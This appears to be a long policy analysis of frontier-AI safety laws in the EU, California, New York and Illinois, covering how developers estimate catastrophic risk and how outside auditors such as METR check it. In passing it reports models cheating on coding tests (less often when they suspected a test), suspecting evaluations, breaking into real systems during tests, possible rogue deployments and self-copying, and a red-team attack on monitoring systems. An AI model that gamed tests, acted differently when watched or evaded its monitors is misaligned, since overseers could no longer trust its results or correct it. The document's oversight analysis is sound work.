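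A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to undermine its controls, even if no physical harm results. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it shows such a risk, so a company that considers the deception harmless might not report it.

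New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts and to pay a share of the scheme's running costs. A developer that operates a frontier model in either state without a current statement can be fined $1,000 a day. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but neither law lets the agency refuse a statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

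**Penalties.** California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins (2026) report the same limits for Illinois, where only the attorney general can enforce the law. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, and its maximum fine in the EU would be $600 million. None of the three state laws defines how to count violations, so the total fine could be higher if a court counted each model or missed report as a separate violation.

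MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final text dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the proposed fines. California protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. Illinois also protects them and requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

### Is it legal to follow a weak framework?

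The main ways a large developer can violate the state laws are failing to publish or submit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. In Illinois, failing to arrange the audit is also a violation. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself one of these violations.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example publishes a framework that says it will test each model 50 times against the large network and will not release one that succeeds in more than 10 percent of attempts. Its next model succeeds in 6 attempts, or 12 percent, but the developer releases it anyway because a rival has just launched a new product. The developer has broken its own framework and can be fined. A second company promises only to "take cyber test results into account" when it decides whether to release a model.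 Its model succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts, and its managers discuss the result before releasing it. The second company has kept its promise, even though its model broke into the network more than three times as often.

The attorney general would have some arguments against the second company. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a single vague sentence may not describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. That argument is stronger in New York, where the law includes the words "in detail". If the company said publicly that its model posed little danger while its own tests suggested otherwise, the statement might be misleading, although the laws excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith. These arguments would not apply to a company that clearly describes a lenient threshold. A company that writes that it will release any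 model that succeeds in fewer than 90 percent of attempts, and then does so, has complied with all three laws. Victims might still sue for negligence, because the laws leave other legal duties in place.

New York's new office can issue rules to carry out the act, which may tighten the requirements somewhat. The act mentions further reporting and publication requirements, such as sending frameworks to the office. It doesn't mention a maximum level of risk, and a developer would probably challenge a rule that set one.

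These laws come close to having the two penalties that Coglianese and Lazer thought management-based regulation needs, one for failing to plan and one for failing to carry out the plan. They have no penalty for planning badly, so a sensible lawyer would probably advise a developer to make vague promises, which carry little legal risk, rather than specific ones that the attorney general can enforce. A developer can also weaken a promise before it becomes inconvenient. Because it has 30 days to publish a material change, it might alter its threshold, release the model and announce the new threshold afterwards. The laws don't settle which version it has to follow in the meantime.

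In the act's opening findings, the California legislature justified this approach by noting that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Under the new law, a company that drops a published commitment without explanation risks a fine as well as bad publicity, and outsiders can compare frameworks and criticise weak ones. A legislature that doesn't know the right threshold for cyberattacks may reasonably prefer this approach to guessing one. The law still depends on someone noticing when a company breaks its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

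A weak framework gives a company less legal protection in the EU. Article 55 requires the company to reduce systemic risks whatever its framework says, and the Code requires signatories to have a state-of-the-art framework. The Commission could therefore act against the company with the 90 percent threshold even if that company had kept every promise. The Commission would have to explain why the threshold leaves too much risk, and neither Article 55 nor the Code sets a figure for this.

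| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | State-of-the-art testing required by law; the Code adds scenarios, risk modelling and estimates in numbers or words | Developer chooses its method and describes it in a framework |
| **Acceptable level** | No figure in the law; signatories set and justify their own tiers, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | Developer sets its own thresholds; no rule that the remaining risk must be acceptable |
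| **Disclosure** | Signatories send a full report to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary | Framework and summaries of assessments published; internal-use summaries and incident reports sent to the state in confidence |
| **Sanction** | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | Up to $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York and Illinois |

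## Can the risks of a frontier model be estimated well enough to satisfy a legal duty?

The developer in the hospital example measured how often its model broke into a test network, then rated the remaining risk "moderate". To express that risk as a number, the developer needs to identify the steps that lead from the model to the harm, then estimate the probability of each step and the severity of the harm.

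One path, over one year, might have three steps. A criminal gang finds a way past the model's safeguards. It uses the model to break into a large hospital's network. The break-in then stops emergency care for so long that patients die. The developer multiplies the probabilities:

*P*(deaths) = *P*(bypass) × *P*(break-in, given bypass) × *P*(deaths, given break-in)

Suppose experts can say only that each of the three steps has a probability between 1 and 10 percent. If each is 1 percent, the probability that all three happen is one in a million, and if each is 10 percent, it is one in a thousand. Tenfold uncertainty about each step becomes thousandfold uncertainty about the combined probability, before anyone has estimated how many patients would die.

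The range is narrower if the errors are independent, because a guess that is too high will often offset one that is too low. If the experts are 90 percent sure of each range, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the product runs from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 4,300, a factor of 10^√3, or about 54. But errors about AI are often connected, which widens the range back towards a factor of 1,000. For example, if the model is more capable than the testers realised, the break-in and the deaths are both more likely than estimated.

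Uncertainty this large can prevent the legal tests for acceptable risk from settling whether a developer must add a safeguard. Suppose the attack would do €1 billion of harm, and a new safeguard would remove 90 percent of the risk for €50,000 a year. At the low end of the thousandfold range, the safeguard prevents €900 of expected harm a year, so neither the negligence formula nor ALARP (with *k* at 3) requires it. At the high end it prevents €900,000 a year, and both tests require it.

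### Why the inputs are weak

Motor insurers can estimate the probability of a crash by counting past crashes. Frontier developers have very few disasters to count, and a short period without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. Four years without a fatal attack of this kind would, taken alone, still be consistent with an annual probability as high as 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Nobody believes the probability is that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from other evidence. Models also improve so quickly that most of the four-year record would cover weaker ones.

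Developers therefore rely on tests, which have trouble keeping up with the most advanced models. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

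METR had already met this problem with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR normally reports how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need for it. The Decoder, a news site, reported that results are unstable for tasks that take a human 16 hours or more, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are that long. If nearly all the strongest models pass a test, it can show that a new model is at least as good as the old one, but not how much better it is.

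Even a test of the right difficulty usually measures a proxy for the real risk. Unlike a real hospital, a test network has no patients, and it may have no security staff to notice an intruder and disconnect the machines. The test may therefore overstate what the model could do in a real attack. It may also understate the danger, because a gang can spend months on one target and combine the model with its own skills. The developer has to convert the test result into a probability of real-world harm, but it seldom has data on how the two are related.

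### Attempts to put numbers on the steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) proposes six steps for turning indicators such as benchmark scores into an estimate of risk. The analyst defines a scenario, breaks it into quantities that someone can estimate, and estimates the risk without AI. The analyst then chooses the indicators, works out how a given score would change each quantity, and combines the results. The aim is a claim of the form "an X percent probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage".

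Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's answers and can revise their own, and from language models simulating additional experts. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a range of outcomes instead of a single figure.

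They found that AI increased the effectiveness, speed and reach of attacks, and they hope the models will help developers decide about releases and policymakers set risk thresholds. Cybercrime suits this method well because investigators and insurers have years of data on attacks without AI. A model of an engineered pandemic would have a much weaker baseline. Estimating an attacker's success from a benchmark score also remains a matter of judgement. The result reflects the experts' stated doubts, but the calculation can't correct a mistake they all share.

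### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a series of assessments that rely mainly on argument and ratings expressed in words. The latest, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It considers three dangers: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

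The argument about misalignment is the most formal. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the full definition of misalignment. Roughly, a model is misaligned when its processing includes something that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors, copy itself to outside computers or undermine decisions in a major government.

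For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic factors the risk into three parts:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

It distinguishes known misalignment from unknown misalignment. It divides the unknown kind into *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear in a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear so rarely that tests could miss it. The ratings are in words.

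| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would anyone prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| **Unknown and pervasive** | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| **Unknown and context-dependent** | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Three more claims support the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably could not misbehave seriously without leaving evidence. Claim 7 is that the eight paths are enough to cover the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk from somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

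Several of these claims rest on weaker ones. Anthropic supports Claim 3, for example, with its experience of earlier models, its experiments in training models to misbehave, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says each of these makes hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

That step is sound if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at even, and each line of evidence is three times as likely if the model is not misaligned in this way as if it is. Together, the four reduce the odds to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1 percent. But if they all depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would show detectable signs, they are much weaker evidence than four independent findings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges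 that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It also lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk have risen slowly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report again rated the risk "very low". In April, Anthropic described the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised the rating for misalignment to "low".

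Mowshowitz points out that the grades have no strict definition. As with "moderate" under the Code of Practice, a reader can't tell whether the August change means the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. In April the risk rose without a change of grade.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems three times during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch of relevant records. In August, the company found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The staff who rated the risk "very low" in the February report therefore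 did not know about the January break-in.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reported that Anthropic maintained its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low and said it had chosen "low" because it was less certain. Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of expected harm. If a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a thousand, the average is about one in 2,000, which is close to the upper figure. The higher rating therefore need not be a concession to bad publicity. Mowshowitz objects that the argument never supported "very low", because Claim 8 already rates one component of the total as low and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts.

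The chapter on biological weapons shows that an estimate of residual risk can also fail simply because the safeguards it assumes are not working. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block help with such weapons, but The Next Web reported that they did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The February estimate falls within that period. Mowshowitz notes that in this chapter Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

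### A correct conclusion on poor evidence

METR has reviewed parts of both the February and August reports. In the February section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. It used AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields. Most of its tests no longer distinguished between strong models, so Anthropic based the rating mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

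METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Even if the 16 people surveyed were a random sample and had all said no, up to 17 percent of Anthropic's researchers could have thought otherwise. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers.

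METR still agreed that the risk was very low, relying on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic's assessment could breach a law that requires a sound assessment, though not one that punishes harm, since no harm occurred and the rating was probably right. The breach would be found only if somebody with METR's knowledge examined the document.

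*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar verdict on the August chapter on misalignment. This short METR review was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the evidence as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

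How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. A good safeguard may also work on the next model, whereas an argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm weakens with every improvement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the internal AI agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It expected its estimates to expire quickly because that robustness was likely to increase substantially within months.

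### Has a threshold already been crossed?

A developer can avoid estimating the probability of a catastrophe by setting a threshold that should be crossed well before one happens. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI sped up the work. Anthropic treats this as a possible early warning of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, with effective gains of a thousandfold or much more within a year.

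The threshold is difficult to measure because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Suppose Anthropic estimates that it now makes in seven months the progress that would have taken a year without AI. Its pace has risen 1.7-fold, which is below the threshold. If the true figure is six months, its pace has doubled, so a one-month error in the estimate would change whether the company has reached the threshold.

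For more direct evidence, Anthropic gave its models past research problems from inside the company and measured how often they found the underlying cause. It excluded problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would reach about 85 percent. The test is closer to real work than a public benchmark, but it covers only the diagnosis of known problems, and researchers also have to decide which problems are worth studying. There was less evidence for other fields. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 percent came from one interview.

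Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If a competent outsider with good access can't tell whether a company's models have crossed a threshold, a regulator will find it hard to prove that the company should have acted on it.

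### What a trial with novices can show

Experiments can study some steps on a path to harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. The researchers compared how many people in each group completed a core set of biology tasks.

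The models made no significant difference. About 5 percent of the people with AI completed the whole set, compared with nearly 7 percent of those without it. This is better evidence than a score on a written test, because it measures what people did at the bench. It counts against the claim that chatbots of that period could quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

The result is weaker as evidence that the models gave no help. The percentages represent only four people who succeeded in one group and five in the other. Even if ten people had succeeded with AI and five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to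 2.62. A risk estimate should use that range rather than assume zero effect because the difference was not significant.

The trial also provides little evidence about newer models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. In an October 2026 reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". The reply gives no figures, so it can't replace the published trial. But a developer that relied on the 2025 result to release a 2026 model would have to explain why that result still applied.

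### When the model suspects a test

To estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, testers put it in invented situations and observe what it does. This works if the model behaves the same way when the situation is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

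Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. They can then conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 percent of such scenarios. But if the model identified 960 of them as likely tests, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it does not identify a scenario as a test. At the same confidence level, 40 clean results are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7 percent, more than twenty times the earlier limit.

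This calculation assumes that suspicion changes behaviour, but a model can mention that a situation looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway. The tests would also be more representative than the calculation implies if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending.

But Anthropic has evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behavior. In an experiment Mowshowitz describes, the company trained an early version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to seek high scores. The model often cheated on coding tasks it could not solve honestly. When the researchers presented the task as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less. The same description made no significant difference before the training. Anthropic argues in its August report that a model's awareness of being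 tested only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines them far more if the model is dangerous, which is the case the tests are supposed to detect.

A model can also cause harm when it mistakes a real situation for a test. In the four break-ins, Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and they attacked real systems. A developer therefore needs to know how its model behaves when it is wrong, in either direction, about whether it is being tested.

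### What a rough estimate can still decide

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra accepts most of these criticisms. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra considers the companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

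Publishing a rough estimate, along with the reasoning behind it, lets outsiders criticise that reasoning. METR could object to the missing survey answer because Anthropic had described its survey, and could not have done so if the company had only announced that it considered its model safe.

A rough estimate can also be enough to settle some decisions, even with a thousandfold range. In the hospital example, a safeguard that removes 90 percent of the risk prevents between €900 and €900,000 of expected harm a year. If it costs €500, the developer should add it even if the lowest figure is right. If it costs €5 million, neither the negligence formula nor ALARP with *k* at 3 would require it, even if the highest figure is right. If two safeguards have the same price, and one halves the chance of a bypass while the other cuts it by 90 percent, the second is better whatever the true probability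 is. The developer can also use the calculation to decide which step to study next.

A developer can therefore satisfy a duty to make a reasoned estimate, provided it shows the full range and updates the estimate when the model changes. A duty to keep the risk below a fixed level is much harder to apply. Suppose the limit for the hospital attack were one in 100,000 a year. With an estimated range from one in a million to one in a thousand, neither the developer nor a regulator could show whether the risk was below the limit, so the result would depend on which of them had the burden of proof.

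## Who checks the assessment, and what can an auditor find?

A regulator who reads only a developer's summary can't tell whether a "moderate" risk rating is based on months of careful testing or a convenient guess, so someone independent has to examine the work behind it. An auditor can check whether the required documents exist, whether the company follows its own procedures, or whether those procedures are adequate to the risk.

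Suppose the frontier developer promises in its framework to run 50 one-hour attempts against the large test network, and not to release the model if more than 10 percent succeed. The developer publishes the framework and a report on its new model, so the documents exist. The logs show 50 one-hour attempts with four successes, and the managers who approved the release had seen the result, so the company followed its procedures. Then a security specialist repeats the test with ten hours per attempt and some hacking tools that anyone can download, and the model succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts. The one-hour test was inadequate because a criminal gang can spend months on one hospital, but an auditor who compared the logs with the framework would have found nothing wrong.

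Checking adequacy takes more work, because the specialist has to run new tests, and the result is easier to dispute. The developer can hardly argue if the logs show only 40 attempts, but if the specialist says that one hour is too short, the developer can reply that a real hospital's security staff would notice a ten-hour intrusion. Outsiders do sometimes judge adequacy. METR (2026), for example, accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate.

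### Which providers may certify themselves in the EU?

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems check their own work. Article 43 sets out the *conformity assessment*, which a provider must complete before it sells a system. The procedure depends on what the system is for.

For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. It confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to look at the admissions company's 40 wrongful rejections before the first university buys the program, although an authority can ask for the documentation later.

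Biometric systems are the exception. They include software that recognises faces at a distance, sorts people by sensitive traits or infers their emotions. Their providers can use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a *notified body*, an independent certifier designated by a member state. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can also inspect the training data, run its own tests if the provider's evidence doesn't satisfy it, and refuse the certificate. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

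So far the Commission has cited only the quality management standard, EN 18286. If the duties applied today, a face-recognition company would therefore need a notified body. Once the Commission cites the remaining standards, including some version of prEN 18228, the company can choose to certify itself, perhaps against risk limits that it set.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure. If the law already requires a notified body to approve a medical device, for example, the approval also covers the AI in it.

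According to the Act's recitals, the legislators limited outside certification of other systems "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. The Commission can later extend it to more of Annex III. A national authority has to vet and designate a certifier before it can act as a notified body, and the Commission then lists it in NANDO, its public database. Member states were slow to set up these authorities, which was one reason for July's postponement, so probably few bodies have been designated so far. A provider that needs a notified body chooses one and pays its fees.

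### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

**Scope.** The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the part of the act on safety frameworks. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, that part also covers reports on new models, summaries of internal-use risk sent to the state, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior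 staff the power to carry out the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act doesn't define "internal controls".

The audit is mainly a compliance check. In the example, the auditor would confirm the 50 one-hour attempts and the managers' approval. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release, but the auditor only has to confirm that the review took place. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary from NYU's Stern School of Business, likewise calls the audit "relatively modest" because it doesn't evaluate the model's capability or whether the safeguards are good enough. The law firm Cooley describes a wider task, in which companies must show that their measures against risk are effective. The statute only partly supports that reading. Its ban on misleading statements might let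 an auditor examine effectiveness to some extent. If the developer told the public that its model couldn't take over a large network, but its staff had warned in an internal memo that one hour was too short to tell, the auditor could report a possible breach.

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets that a rival or a hostile government would want, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a critical report a year later. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring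 such specialists for the job.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The audit clause doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, or bar people who recently worked for the developer from working on the audit.

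Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. It can make the same redactions as in its reports on new models. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The auditor might read the memo about the one-hour test, while the attorney general gets a report with the passage about it blacked out. A court could presumably order the developer to hand over the original, but the attorney general would need some reason to go to court.

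A developer that skips the audit can be fined. A bad result carries no separate penalty, but a deviation that the auditor finds may itself be a violation. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit, so that developers can find and fix problems before the law requires a published report.

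### Are there auditing standards for frontier AI?

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a long-established set of professional rules for auditing financial statements, but frontier AI has no equivalent.

Some general standards would help auditors. Accountants use ISAE 3000, an international standard, to examine claims about matters other than financial accounts. It covers planning, evidence and the wording of the opinion, and it requires suitable criteria for judging the claims. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Neither ISAE 3000 nor ISO/IEC 42006 specifies test conditions for models, such as how long a model should have to break into a test network.

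The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI, has written a more specific document, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations of AI. It mostly covers the terms on which evaluators work, so it is closer to a code of ethics than to a manual for judging a safety test.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 is weak even on independence, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because it is too lenient about family and friends. In one of the essay's examples, the company offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary while the evaluation is under way. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes the company will grant access again.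 The Illinois act has much the same gaps. A job offer to one member of the audit team may not count as a "financial interest", and no rule can stop an auditor from wanting to be hired again the next year.

According to NYU Stern, trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill, calling its audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods, and that a compliance audit doesn't need an agreed definition of a safe model.

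The reply works for compliance, because an auditor can compare logs with a framework using existing skills, provided the framework contains definite commitments. NYU Stern acknowledges that several developers' frameworks don't. It quotes one that says "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can't break. On whether a framework is adequate, the trade groups have a better case, since a mandate creates demand for auditors but not the science they would need. Financial auditing only partly supports the claim that mandates create professions, because accountants already had firms, examinations and state licences when Congress made audits compulsory for American listed companies in the 1930s.

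It is also unclear who will do the audits. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, expects that developers could use the four big accounting firms or members of the AI Evaluator Forum, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The accounting firms have thousands of trained auditors but little experience of testing frontier models, while the Forum's members have that experience but few trained auditors. The competence rule would let them work together, for example with an accounting firm leading the audit and hiring model testers for the technical parts.

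Licensing would make it easier to tell a competent auditor from a cheap one. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to audit them. Virginia has passed a law requiring state officials to study whether such a system is feasible and what effects it would have. Illinois could act sooner, and NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

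### METR at Anthropic

While the legislatures wait for auditors, some developers have voluntarily given outsiders access. The fullest record is of METR's access to Anthropic, and it shows how the terms changed over about a year.

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report came out in October 2025. Anthropic gave the reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). More reviews followed in 2026. METR published its review of the February risk report in two versions because it expected Anthropic to amend the report, and it recommended that readers use the original. METR's *Updates* also records that in March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. This tested whether a safeguard works, which goes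 further than the compliance audit in Illinois.

Until recently, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August chapter on misalignment, the company had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not change its conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company can block a report may write more cautiously, and readers of the published version can't tell whether that happened.

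In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced wider, "employee-like" access for a team from METR, which would publish the results of its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes quoted Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that access was not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

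The first large report produced with this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

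The access still showed that, in the private version of its August report, Anthropic was less sure than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Neither a reader of the public version nor an auditor who checked only that it existed would have had reason to suspect that the figure was so close to the threshold.

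### Can METR be a meaningful check?

METR has been open about its ties to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR statement that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also says it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Its website states that it has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. It promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it couldn't remove. Most of its money comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced funding commitments of about $71 million over six months.

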